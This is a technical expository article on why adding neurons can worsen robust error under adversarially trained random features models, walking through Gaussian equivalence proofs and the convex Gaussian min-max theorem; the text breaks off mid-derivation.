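# How overparameterization can harm robust generalization in random features models

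## Random features models, adversarial training and double descent

A random features model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer uses fixed random weights to turn each input into a list of numbers, and training fits a weighted sum of those numbers to the data. Rahimi and Recht proposed the model in 2007 as a faster approximation to kernel regression, which becomes slow on large datasets. Theorists have since adopted it because it is about the simplest model in which they can change the number of parameters, keep everything else the same, and still calculate the error exactly.

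Networks with far more parameters than training examples often predict new data well, but they also often fail when someone makes a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which fits the network to worst-case versions of its training examples. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived exactly how a random features model behaves under this training. They found that adding neurons can raise the model's error on adversarially altered inputs even when it lowers the error on unaltered ones.

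### The model and the data

Let x be an input with d coordinates. A model with N neurons (its width) computes

f(x) = Σₗ θₗ σ(wₗ·x), with l running from 1 to N.

Each wₗ is a random direction, uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and independent of the data. The activation σ is nonlinear, and Hassani and Javanmard use a shifted ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), where the constant makes the average output of every neuron zero. The model is f(x) = θ·σ(Wx), where the rows of the matrix W are the wₗ. Training adjusts only the N numbers in θ, so N is both the number of neurons and the number of trained parameters. The model is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, so fitting it by squared error is ordinary least squares on N random features.

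The data are simple on purpose:

y = β·x + ξ, with x ~ N(0, I), ξ ~ N(0, τ²) and ‖β‖ = 1.

The learner receives n independent pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) without knowing β or that the relation is linear. Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it may seem for a nonlinear model. Mei and Montanari (2019) showed in *The generalization error of random features regression* that when N and n grow in proportion to d, random features regression learns only the linear part of a target, and the nonlinear part affects the error much as label noise does. In one simulation with d = 100 and n = 300, they replaced label noise of variance 0.5 with a quadratic term of the same power, and the error curves almost coincided.

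### Error under attack

The standard error is the expected squared error on a fresh, unperturbed input, E[(y − f(x))²]. (Mei and Montanari measure the distance to the noiseless target instead, which is smaller by exactly τ². That constant does not depend on N and leaves the shape of every curve alone.)

For the robust error, or adversarial risk, imagine an adversary who knows the trained model and the test input, and who may add to the input any vector δ of Euclidean length at most ε, the perturbation budget. The label stays as it was. The robust error is

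E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − f(x + δ))² ],

and at ε = 0 it reduces to the standard error.

Robust empirical risk minimization is the same expression with the n training examples in place of the expectation. The learner chooses the θ that minimizes

(1/2n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − θ·σ(W(xᵢ + δᵢ)))².

Each training example has its own worst-case perturbation, so the learner in effect tries to predict yᵢ throughout a ball around xᵢ. The objective is still convex in θ, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The inner maximum is difficult to compute, because it has no exact closed-form solution when σ is nonlinear.

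For a linear model f(x) = θ·x it does have one, and the answer is a good guide to what robust error rewards. The worst δ has length ε and points along θ or against it, whichever makes the miss larger. The worst-case squared loss is therefore (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)². Averaging over the Gaussian data, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, obtained a formula that, with S for the standard error, amounts to

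robust error = S + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖√S + ε²‖θ‖².

The formula depends on both the standard error S and ‖θ‖, the length of the model's gradient with respect to its input. It can be hard to make both small. Suppose the learner recovers the true coefficients, θ = β, and the noise is τ² = 0.5. Its standard error is then 0.5, the lowest any model can achieve, but its robust error at ε = 1 is about 2.63. A model that outputs zero for every input has a robust error of only 1.5, since no perturbation can change its output. At ε = 0.1, the true coefficients have a robust error of about 0.62, well below the zero model's 1.5. Adversarial training accepts a higher S in exchange for a smaller ‖θ‖, and the best balance depends on ε.

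### The proportional limit and the size of the budget

At any finite size, the error of a trained model depends on the particular draw of W and of the data, and it has no simple formula. The theory therefore takes N, n and d to infinity together, with N/d → ψ₁ and n/d → ψ₂ for positive constants ψ₁ and ψ₂. In this proportional limit, the randomness averages out and the robust error converges to a value that depends only on ψ₁, ψ₂, τ² and ε. The overparameterization ratio N/n equals ψ₁/ψ₂, and when it is above 1 there are more trained parameters than examples. The older statistical approach of fixing N and letting n grow would exclude that regime. "Infinite width" here means that N is larger than any constant multiple of d.

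The limit is a good approximation even at modest sizes. Hassani and Javanmard ran gradient descent on the robust objective with d = 100 and n = 300, and the averaged results were close to the theoretical curves. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) later gave a formula for the standard error of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on ‖θ‖²), with guarantees at finite size if the features satisfy a concentration condition.

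Throughout, the perturbation budget ε stays fixed as the input dimension d grows. A Gaussian input x has length about √d, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the input like ε/√d. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit, √d is 28, and a budget of 1 is less than 4 percent of the input's length.

A random perturbation of length ε shifts β·x by only about ε/√d, while one along β shifts it by ε. For comparison, β·x has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary gets the larger shift by changing every coordinate slightly, with the signs chosen so that the changes add up. The same thing happens inside the random features model. A perturbation of length ε moves the input wₗ·x of any single neuron by at most ε, and typically by far less, but the output is a sum over N neurons, and the adversary chooses the perturbation to change that sum.

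Nonlinear networks with random weights are also vulnerable to small perturbations. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. At a typical input x of length √d, the output is of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, and the gradient's length stays above a positive constant near x. Following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, again up to logarithmic factors, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step suffices, and for smooth activations their result covers any width below exponential in d. Both proofs show that attacks begin to succeed at perturbation lengths of order 1, but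 they concern untrained networks and don't establish how fitting the data changes the gradient. Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on networks trained to distinguish even from odd digits, using MNIST images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 test images, they found a successful perturbation only a few units long.

### Double descent

Textbooks describe test error as U-shaped in model size, because models with too few parameters miss the pattern and models with too many fit the noise. In double descent, test error falls again as the model grows further. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by training random features models, with complex exponentials as the activation, on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error followed the U and peaked when the number of features N equaled the number of training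 examples n = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. As N increased further, test error fell below the bottom of the U. The kernel method that corresponds to infinite N had lower test error than every finite width.

The peak occurs where interpolation, the exact fitting of every training label, first becomes possible. At N = n there is generally exactly one interpolating θ, and its coefficients must be very large to fit label noise and anything else the features represent poorly. With more neurons there are infinitely many interpolating θ. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, and each added feature can reduce that norm. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a line. With 40 random ReLU features, the fit has a coefficient norm (rescaled for width) of about 695. With 4,000 features, the norm is about 159 and the fitted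 curve is visibly smoother.

Mei and Montanari proved that this picture holds for random features ridge regression in the proportional limit. They split the standard error into variance, which comes from noise in the labels, and bias, which would remain if the noise were averaged away. As the penalty goes to zero, both parts diverge at N/n = 1, so the peak appears even when the labels contain no noise. Beyond the peak, both strictly decrease with N. In the cases they plotted at a fixed positive penalty, the error was lowest at infinite width. If the penalty is tuned separately for each width, the peak disappears and the error only falls as neurons are added. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended this last result to arbitrary targets, assuming that the features can be treated statistically as Gaussian.

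### Why a linear model will not do

Linear regression also has a double descent curve, and its algebra is much easier. But f(x) = θ·x has exactly d parameters, one for each input coordinate, so adding a parameter means adding a coordinate, which changes the problem as well as the model.

The effect is plain in the exact risk that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived for inputs with independent coordinates. Let γ = d/n and ‖β‖ = 1. The standard error in excess of τ² tends to

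- τ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- (1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The excess error peaks at γ = 1 and then falls again, but with τ² = 0.2 it only gets down to about 0.69, near γ = 1.8. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.2, and it goes to zero as γ does. The term 1 − 1/γ limits the second descent. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the shortest interpolating θ lies within that span, so the fit misses a share 1 − n/d of the signal, and this share grows with d. Hastie and colleagues construct linear models whose lowest error lies past the peak, but these need extra structure, such as relevant coordinates hidden from the regression or coordinates that are each a noisy reading of a few underlying variables.

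This makes results on the adversarial robustness of linear models hard to interpret. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarially trained linear regression still shows double descent in its error on unperturbed inputs, with a peak that moves to larger d/n as ε grows. The error is still lowest in the underparameterized regime, but in this model extra parameters do harm even without an adversary. Because d is also the input dimension, a fixed ε becomes a relatively weaker attack as the model grows. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), a study of wide networks whose weights barely change during training, describes existing work on the robustness of overfitted estimators as almost exclusively about linear regression.

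In a random features model, one can fix the data, the dimension and the budget, and vary only the width N. Baseline performance also improves with width, so if robust error gets worse as N grows, a general decline in the model's performance cannot explain it.

There are decent reasons to expect the second descent to survive when error is measured under attack. Past the peak, wider models interpolate with smaller coefficients and smoother functions, and a smoother function should be harder to attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) offers some support from deep networks, reporting that doubling the width of an adversarially trained network from 10 to 20 times a base size cut its robust test error at the end of training from 51.4 to 48.8 percent. But the ordinary theory concerns fitting the labels only at the training points, whereas the robust objective penalizes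 errors anywhere in a ball around each point, and the best model for that objective may not interpolate at all. An exact answer requires finding the minimizer of the robust objective when the features σ(Wx) are far from Gaussian. The way to do this is to show that replacing them with Gaussian features leads to the same error.

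## Replacing nonlinear features by Gaussian ones

The replacement begins with the activation. Each neuron receives z = wₗ·x, and because wₗ has length one and x is Gaussian, z is a standard Gaussian variable. Write G for such a variable. Any activation with finite variance splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + μ₂σ⊥(z),

where μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)] and μ₂² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². With these coefficients, σ⊥(G) has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with G. For the shifted ReLU, μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = ½ and μ₂² = ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. The split is easy to see in this case, because max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear part is z/2, and the remainder is |z|/2 minus its average. The linear part accounts for about 73 percent of a neuron's variance.

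The remainder has no correlation with z, yet z determines it completely. The Gaussian substitute ignores that dependence. In place of the feature vector σ(Wx), Hassani and Javanmard use

φ = μ₁Wx + μ₂u, with u ~ N(0, I),

where u consists of N independent Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for every example and independent of x. (If μ₀ is not zero, one adds it to every coordinate.) The matrix W, the input x and the label y stay as they were. Gaussian equivalence is the result that, in the proportional limit, a model trained on φ has the same training and test errors as one trained on σ(Wx).

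The substitute is far easier to analyze. For the shifted ReLU, its output θ·φ = (½Wᵀθ)·x + μ₂θ·u is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise, and for a fixed θ its standard error is

τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + (¼ − 1/(2π))‖θ‖².

The terms are the label noise, the error in the linear coefficients, and the noise that the remainder adds. The substitute also explains Mei and Montanari's finding that random features regression learns only the linear part of a target in this limit. Since u contains no information about x, no choice of θ can make θ·φ fit the nonlinear part.

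### Why the substitution is plausible

The individual coordinates of σ(Wx) and φ are very different. For a typical input, about half of the shifted-ReLU neurons equal exactly −1/√(2π), whereas Gaussian coordinates almost never equal each other. The d coordinates of x also determine all of σ(Wx), while φ depends on N additional random numbers.

Training and testing use the features only through the output θ·σ(Wx), which they compare with the label. This output is a sum of N terms, so if no single weight dominates and the neurons depend only weakly on one another, a central limit theorem applies, and the output and the signal β·x are close to jointly Gaussian. Means and covariances determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian features φ only have to reproduce those. The condition on the weights is essential because if θ selected a single neuron, the output would have the distribution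 of one shifted ReLU, which is far from Gaussian.

The covariances nearly match. If two neurons' directions have inner product ρ, which is typically of order 1/√d, their linear parts have covariance ρ/4, which φ reproduces exactly, and their remainders have covariance of about ρ²/(4π), which φ sets to zero. At d = 100, a typical ρ is 0.1, so φ keeps a covariance of 0.025 and drops one of about 0.0008.

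However, there are about N² such pairs, so the small errors could add up. For the ReLU, the errors share a cause, the length of x. When x is longer than average, |wₗ·x| tends to be larger for every neuron, and all the remainders rise together. The length of x fluctuates by a relative amount of about 1/√(2d), and the effect on the output is proportional to the sum of the weights, Σₗ θₗ, so it is negligible only if that sum stays well below √d. An odd activation, one for which σ(−z) = −σ(z), has no such common shift, because the neurons with positive and negative z move in opposite directions.

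In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) compared the true features with the Gaussian substitute in simulations of moderate size. They fixed d = 200 and n = 600, varied N, and averaged over 100 trials. They fitted a regression with ReLU features and squared loss, and a binary classifier with tanh features and logistic loss. In both cases, the true features and the Gaussian substitute gave very close training and test errors, and both matched the theoretical curves for the Gaussian model.

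### From fixed weights to trained weights

In 2020, Goldt and co-authors proved a central limit theorem of this kind for weights chosen independently of the features. It does not cover trained weights, because θ then depends on the features. That dependence is weak for any one example, but it does not vanish in the limit. Hu and Lu demonstrated this with a tanh classifier at d = 600, N = 900 and n = 1,800. The classifier's outputs on its own training examples were visibly non-Gaussian, and more so when the regularization was weaker. Training on σ(Wx) and training on φ also give two different weight vectors, so a theorem about a single shared θ cannot establish that the two have the same error.

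Mei and Montanari avoided the general form of this problem because ridge regression has an explicit solution. They calculated its error with random matrix theory and observed that it matched the error of the noisy linear model. Goldt, with a partly different group of co-authors, established the equivalence for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. The current weights are then always independent of the next example, which removes the difficulty. Hu and Lu proved the equivalence for weights that minimize a general convex training loss over the whole dataset. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, credit Montanari and Saeed (2022) with extending such results to some neural tangent models, which approximate a two-layer network as linear in small changes of its first-layer weights. Exact results for robust classifiers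 whose inputs come from hidden variables also rely on the equivalence.

Hu and Lu's proof uses the Lindeberg method, a century-old way of proving central limit theorems by replacing random variables one at a time. They apply it to training examples. In the original training problem, all n examples have their true features σ(Wxᵢ). The proof replaces the first example's features with its Gaussian features φ₁, then does the same for the second, and so on until all n have Gaussian features. Each stage has its own minimum training loss. If every replacement changes that minimum by much less than a 1/n share of the total, then the first and last problems have the same limit. Hu and Lu divide the minimum loss by N and bound the expected change per replacement by N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Since n is proportional to N, the n replacements together change it by at most about N^(−1/2).

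To bound one swap, they leave the example out altogether. Let θ₋ₖ be the weights that minimize the loss on all the other examples. These weights do not depend on example k in either of its versions. Now put the example back with feature vector r, which may be σ(Wxₖ) or φₖ. One extra example moves the weights only slightly, so a quadratic approximation to the rest of the loss is accurate, and the minimum rises by about

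min over z of { ℓ(z; yₖ) + (z − r·θ₋ₖ)²/(2γ) },

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Here z is the prediction for example k after refitting. Moving it toward yₖ lowers the loss on that example but raises the loss on the others, and γ sets the price: the larger γ is, the cheaper it is to move the prediction.

This expression depends on the N numbers in r only through r·θ₋ₖ and γ. In high dimensions, γ is nearly constant, with the same value for both versions of the features. The weights θ₋ₖ are independent of r, so the central limit theorem for fixed weights applies to their prediction, r·θ₋ₖ. Both versions therefore raise the minimum by the same expected amount, to leading order. Hu and Lu also had to show that no single entry of θ₋ₖ is large, which they describe as a nontrivial challenge.

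To extend the argument from the training loss to the test error, Hu and Lu use the fact that the substitute's test error depends on θ only through the output's variance and its covariance with the true signal. They add a small multiple t of one of these quantities to the training loss and repeat the argument. At t = 0, the derivative of the minimum with respect to t equals that quantity at the trained weights. If the two models' minima have the same limit for every small t, and the limit is differentiable at zero, the derivatives also agree. The two models then have the same output variance, covariance with the signal and test error.

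### ReLU features and the adversarial loss

Hu and Lu assume an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, but the ReLU is not odd and has a kink at zero. They regard oddness as a limitation of their proof and expect the equivalence to hold more widely, and their ReLU simulation supports this. But Hassani and Javanmard needed a theorem that covers the ReLU and a different loss. In Hu and Lu's setting, the loss on an example depends on θ only through the prediction. Under adversarial attack, it also depends on how steeply the prediction changes with the input, which is a separate function of θ.

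Hassani and Javanmard still swapped the features one at a time, but they returned to the central limit theorem of Goldt and co-authors, which does not require an odd activation. The theorem's error bound grows with the sum of the weights, which multiplies the shared fluctuation in the length of x. They therefore added to the training loss a penalty proportional to (log d/d)(Σₗ θₗ)², which keeps the sum below a constant times √(d/log d). The contribution of the shared fluctuation then disappears in the limit, although slowly.

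They also smoothed the loss. Expanding the squared adversarial loss gives a term proportional to |y − θ·σ(Wx)|, which has a kink where the prediction is exactly right. They wrote the product containing this term as √h and replaced it with √(h + c) for a small constant c, which changes the product by at most √c. They then added small penalties on ‖θ‖² and ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖². These penalties make the minimizer stable and serve the same purpose as Hu and Lu's extra terms, since differentiating with respect to the size of a penalty shows that the penalized quantity has the same limit in both models.

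Robust empirical risk minimization has none of these penalties, so Hassani and Javanmard must remove them at the end. They first let d go to infinity with the smoothing and the regularization held fixed, then let both shrink to zero. The resulting formula applies to training without regularization.

### The attack comes first

The order of the main steps matters just as much. Hassani and Javanmard first solve the adversary's attack on the true ReLU network and then replace the features with Gaussian ones, rather than solving the attack on the Gaussian model.

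The attack on the true network is tractable because a perturbation of bounded length pushes few neurons across the kink. At most about d^(2/3) log d of the N neurons have an input within d^(−1/3) of zero, and the perturbation can shift only about d^(2/3) neurons by more than that distance. The rest respond linearly. The worst-case miss for a given example is therefore

|y − θ·σ(Wx)| + ε × (length of the model's gradient at x),

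with an error of order log(d)/d^(1/6). For all but a vanishing share of the examples, the gradient's length is close to the model's sensitivity, its root mean square over inputs. Call this s(θ). The training loss for one example becomes (|y − θ·σ(Wx)| + ε·s(θ))², up to the factor of one half. Only at this point do Hassani and Javanmard replace σ(Wx) by φ. The term s(θ) still describes the original network.

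The reverse order underestimates the network's sensitivity to attack. Suppose the adversary attacks the substitute θ·φ = (½Wᵀθ)·x + μ₂θ·u. Changing x changes the linear part but not u, so the sensitivity is ½‖Wᵀθ‖. In the true network, the remainder |z|/2 also changes with x, with slope ½ or −½ at every neuron. These slopes have nearly independent signs, so the squared sensitivity is about ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖², and the attack on the substitute misses the second term.

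That term is substantial. For example, when N = 2d and θ is the shortest weight vector whose linear part equals the true coefficients, ½Wᵀθ = β, ‖θ‖² is about 4 and the squared sensitivity is about 2, whereas the substitute would give 1. With τ² = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.86 in both calculations. The robust error at ε = 1, computed from the formula for linear models with the sensitivity in place of ‖θ‖, is about 4.96 for the true network and about 3.35 for the attacked substitute. Training on the attacked substitute would also generally give the wrong θ, because its loss would not penalize the slopes of the remainders.

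This is consistent with Gaussian equivalence, which concerns the distribution of the output at a random input. The effect of an attack depends on how the output changes between two neighboring inputs, x and x + δ, and two functions can have the same distribution of values but very different gradients. For example, the ReLU's remainder contributes only 0.091‖θ‖² to the variance of the output, but 0.25‖θ‖² to the squared sensitivity.

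The error bounds in these proofs are of little use for networks of practical size. The quantity log(d)/d^(1/6) is about 2.1 at d = 100 and still about 1.4 at d = 1,000,000, before multiplying by any constants. The bound in the central limit step shrinks even more slowly, like 1/√(log d). The evidence that the theory works at d = 100 comes from Hassani and Javanmard's simulations.

### Where the equivalence fails

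All of this assumes that N and n grow in proportion to d. Wen and colleagues found that the Gaussian substitute can give the wrong error in the quadratic regime, where N and n grow in proportion to d².

Wen and colleagues' main experiment uses ReLU features, d = 50, n = 1,250 and two kinds of target. One is a polynomial in a single projection u·x, where u is a fixed direction, and the other spreads quadratic and cubic terms with random coefficients over all the coordinates. Both targets have the same Gaussian substitute, so the theory predicts the same errors for both. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss (a standard loss for classification) and tested with either squared error or the misclassification rate. The prediction was right in all four combinations for the spread-out target, but only with squared loss and squared error for the single-direction target.

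The reason is clearest in a simpler model that they work through, ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials of x. Suppose the target is ((u·x)² − 1)/√2. With n of order d², there are enough data to learn part of it, and the fitted function is approximately

α((u·x)² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian noise,

where α is the share of the target that the regression recovers. The first term is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable. It is skewed, and it stays skewed however large d becomes, because it depends on one direction only and there is nothing to average over. The substitute has the right mean and covariance but puts a Gaussian variable in its place. Squared test error depends only on means and covariances, so it still comes out right, while the misclassification rate depends on the whole distribution. If the target instead combines many quadratic terms, none of them dominant, the central limit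 theorem applies again and the skew disappears.

Replacing the features by Gaussian ones is safer in the proportional limit, where n grows in proportion to d, because the model then learns only the linear part of the target. A linear function of a Gaussian input is Gaussian even if it depends on a single direction.

Wen and colleagues repair the substitute by leaving a small part of it non-Gaussian. In the example of quadratic regression, let θ∗ be the unit vector of coefficients that represents the target. Their replacement for the features is

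((u·x)² − 1)/√2 · θ∗ + (I − θ∗θ∗ᵀ)g,

with g a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. The coordinate along θ∗ keeps its true distribution, and all the others become Gaussian. They call this the conditional Gaussian equivalent model, because one conditions on the few directions that matter to the target and treats everything else as Gaussian. They proved that it gives the correct training and test errors for random features models in the quadratic regime, for a large class of losses and targets. The proof again goes by swaps, this time in two phases, from the true features to a partly Gaussian model and from there to the conditional one. Since only a few non-Gaussian coordinates remain, the usual tools for Gaussian problems still work.

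This failure does not affect Hassani and Javanmard's theorem on adversarial training, because the theorem holds in the proportional limit, where the failure does not occur. Their loss contains an absolute value, so it is not quadratic in the prediction, and using the ordinary Gaussian substitute with N and n of order d² would require a new proof. The substitute might still work there, since their target is linear and the failures that Wen and colleagues demonstrate involve targets with a quadratic part.

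In practice, the boundary between the regimes is blurred, because a single dataset has a fixed n and d, which don't determine how n scales with d. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so n is about 77 times d but also about a tenth of d². Hassani and Javanmard plot some theoretical curves for n/d as large as 1,000, but at d = 100, a ratio of 100 already means n = d². Curves for such large ratios describe inputs of much higher dimension than the simulations used.

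The evidence for Gaussian substitutes is mostly empirical for real data and trained first layers. Wen and colleagues cite extensive numerical studies in which Gaussian models accurately predicted errors on real data and with features from trained networks. The proofs for random features do not cover these cases because they assume Gaussian inputs, and rows of W that are independent of the data and nearly orthogonal to one another. Training the first layer on the same examples removes the independence. If training also aligns many neurons with one direction that matters to the target, their remainders become similar functions of a single projection, and a sum of similar terms need not be Gaussian.

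## From the Gaussian model to an exact formula for robust error

Once the features are Gaussian, the robust error of any given θ follows from a short calculation. Finding the θ that adversarial training produces is much harder, because the training problem has no explicit solution.

### The robust error of given output weights

Fix the output weights θ. In the Gaussian model, the residual y − θ·φ is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance M² is the standard error from the previous section:

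M² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + (¼ − 1/(2π))‖θ‖².

The adversary increases the absolute value of the residual by εs, where s is the model's sensitivity. The robust error is therefore the average of (|r| + εs)² over a Gaussian residual r with standard deviation M. The average of |r| is √(2/π)·M, so expanding the square gives

robust error = M² + 2√(2/π)·εMs + ε²s².

This is the formula for linear models, with M² in place of S and s in place of ‖θ‖. Hassani and Javanmard prove that it holds in the proportional limit for the true random features model, under the conditions on the weights that Gaussian equivalence requires.

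Take τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, and suppose a model has M = 0.9 and s = 0.8. (At N = 2d, the shortest θ whose linear part is 0.56β comes very close to this.) Its robust error is

0.81 + 1.15 + 0.64 = 2.60.

This model has a much lower standard error and a much higher robust error than the zero model, whose standard and robust errors are both 1.5. The middle term, which multiplies the ordinary residual by the sensitivity, is the largest of the three. When ε is below about 0.47, the model's robust error is also lower than the zero model's.

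### The lowest standard error at each width

Minimizing M² over θ is a ridge regression problem, and it has an explicit solution. Let Σ = ¼WWᵀ + (¼ − 1/(2π))I be the covariance matrix of the features φ. The best weights are θ₀ = ½Σ⁻¹Wβ. Write σ² for the standard error they achieve. Any other weights have

M² = σ² + ‖Σ^{1/2}(θ − θ₀)‖².

So σ² is the lowest standard error that any output weights can reach at a given width, even weights chosen with full knowledge of β. It depends on N/d and the label noise, but not on n or ε.

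Hassani and Javanmard calculate σ² from the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices such as WWᵀ. Let a = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363, the variance of a neuron's nonlinear remainder relative to that of its linear part. In an input direction where WᵀW has eigenvalue t, the best weights leave a fraction a/(a + t) of the signal's variance unexplained. Averaging this fraction over the eigenvalues gives their expression, which simplifies to

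σ² = τ² + ½[√((1 − ψ₁ + a)² + 4aψ₁) + 1 − ψ₁ − a],

with ψ₁ the limit of N/d. At N = d, the square root is about 1.259, and the term added to τ² is (1.259 − 0.363)/2 = 0.448. The table gives this term for three widths, along with the sensitivity of the weights θ₀ and their robust error when τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1.

| N/d | σ² − τ² | Sensitivity of θ₀ | Robust error of θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.91 | 3.20 |
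| 3 | 0.145 | 1.03 | 3.02 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

The floor falls with width for two reasons. First, a model with fewer than d neurons misses part of β because the directions wₗ do not span the input space. Second, each neuron's remainder acts as noise, even when there are more than d neurons and the directions do span the space. Spreading the weights over more neurons averages this noise out, and for wide models σ² − τ² is roughly 0.36·d/N.

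At ε = 1, the weights with the lowest standard error do worse under attack than the zero model at every width in the table, though their robust error falls as neurons are added. The lowest robust error that any weights can achieve also cannot rise with width, because a wider model can match a narrower one by giving its extra neurons zero weight. So if a trained model's robust error rises with N, training on n examples must be producing worse weights, with a larger distance from θ₀ or a higher sensitivity.

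### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

The trained weights minimize a loss that contains absolute values and depends on an n × N random matrix of features. To analyze these weights, Hassani and Javanmard use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces the random matrix with two random vectors.

Let A be an n × N matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let g and h be independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and N entries. The theorem compares

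Φ = min over z, max over u of { u·Az + F(z, u) }

with

Φ′ = min over z, max over u of { ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z + F(z, u) }.

Here z and u range over closed, bounded, convex sets, and F is continuous, convex in z and concave in u. Then for every number c and every t > 0,

P(|Φ − c| > t) ≤ 2·P(|Φ′ − c| ≥ t).

If Φ′ converges to a constant in high dimensions, Φ therefore converges to the same constant.

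Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, trace the theorem to an inequality that Gordon published in 1988. Gordon's inequality, which does not require convexity, shows only that Φ is unlikely to fall well below Φ′. *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) derives it from a more general theorem of Gordon's by comparing covariances. It first adds to u·Az an independent Gaussian number times ‖u‖‖z‖, so that both random expressions have the same variance. For unit vectors, the covariance between the values at (z, u) and (z′, u′) is then larger in the original problem, by (1 − z·z′)(1 − u·u′). Values at different z are therefore more strongly correlated, so a minimum over z tends not to go as low. The added number is negative half the time, and removing it introduces the factor of 2 in the bound.

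When F is convex in z and concave in u, swapping the minimum and maximum in Φ does not change its value. Gordon's inequality with the roles of z and u reversed then shows that Φ is also unlikely to rise well above Φ′. Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit Stojnic with the idea of combining the inequality with convexity.

Ordinary least squares is a good illustration. Suppose there are n examples, N < n Gaussian features, and label noise e with variance σ² per example. If z is the error in the fitted coefficients, training minimizes ‖e − Az‖, which equals the maximum of u·(e − Az) over all u of length at most 1. The theorem replaces u·Az with the two-vector expression. For a given length ‖z‖ = α, the best u points along e − αg, a vector of length about √n·√(σ² + α²). The best z points along h, which has length about √N. The whole problem reduces to

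min over α ≥ 0 of √n·√(σ² + α²) − √N·α,

and the minimum is at α² = σ²N/(n − N). With N = d and σ² = τ², this is the excess error of underparameterized linear regression that Hastie and co-authors found.

The theorem concerns the minimum value of a loss, but this example used it to find the length of the minimizer. Thrampoulidis and colleagues justify that step as follows. Suppose Φ′ is smallest at the length α*, and is then minimized again over only those z whose length differs from α* by more than some small amount. If the limit of this restricted minimum is strictly higher than the limit of the unrestricted one, then the minimizer in the original problem also has a length close to α*, with probability approaching 1.

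The theorem requires Gaussian entries, although its predictions may hold more widely. In simulations of a sparse regression problem with 768 unknowns, Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that the predictions remained accurate when every entry of the matrix was ±1. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) applies the same theorem to random features models trained without an adversary.

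### Applying the theorem to adversarial training

The inner maximum in adversarial training is over perturbations of the inputs, so the problem does not appear to have the required min-max form. Hassani and Javanmard have already solved that maximum by this stage, which leaves a loss of ½(|vᵢ| + εs)² on example i, where vᵢ is the residual.

They then change variables. Since y and φ are jointly Gaussian, each label splits into yᵢ = θ₀·φᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ has variance σ² and is independent of the features. Let z = Σ^{1/2}(θ − θ₀) measure how far the weights are from the best ones. Its length α satisfies M² = σ² + α². The features themselves are Σ^{1/2} times vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and these vectors form the rows of A. Training becomes

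min over z and v of (1/2n) Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + εs)², subject to v = e − Az.

The sensitivity s is a function of z, since z determines θ.

Adding the term u·(Az − e + v)/√d and maximizing over u, which has one entry per training example, removes the constraint. The maximum is infinite unless v is the true vector of residuals, so the minimization excludes every other v. The random matrix A now appears only in u·Az, and the remaining terms are convex in z and v and linear in u. After restricting z and u to bounded sets large enough to contain the solution, Hassani and Javanmard can apply the theorem. With N = n = 300, the theorem replaces the 90,000 entries of A with the 600 entries of g and h.

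The next task is to reduce the vectors to scalars. The vector u enters only through its direction, which is easy to optimize, and its length β. That leaves

(β/√d)·(‖αg − e + v‖ + h·z)

plus the training loss. In the least squares example, one could now simply choose the best direction for z. Here z also determines the sensitivity, so the direction that fits the data best may be a costly one. Hassani and Javanmard separate the two effects by writing the loss as a maximum of functions that are linear in z. This introduces another vector, and once they have optimized its direction, only a length γ remains. At the solution, γ is the rate at which the training loss rises with s. It equals ε times the average worst-case miss on the training examples.

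The remaining expressions contain lengths of vectors, which are awkward because they mix all the coordinates. The identity

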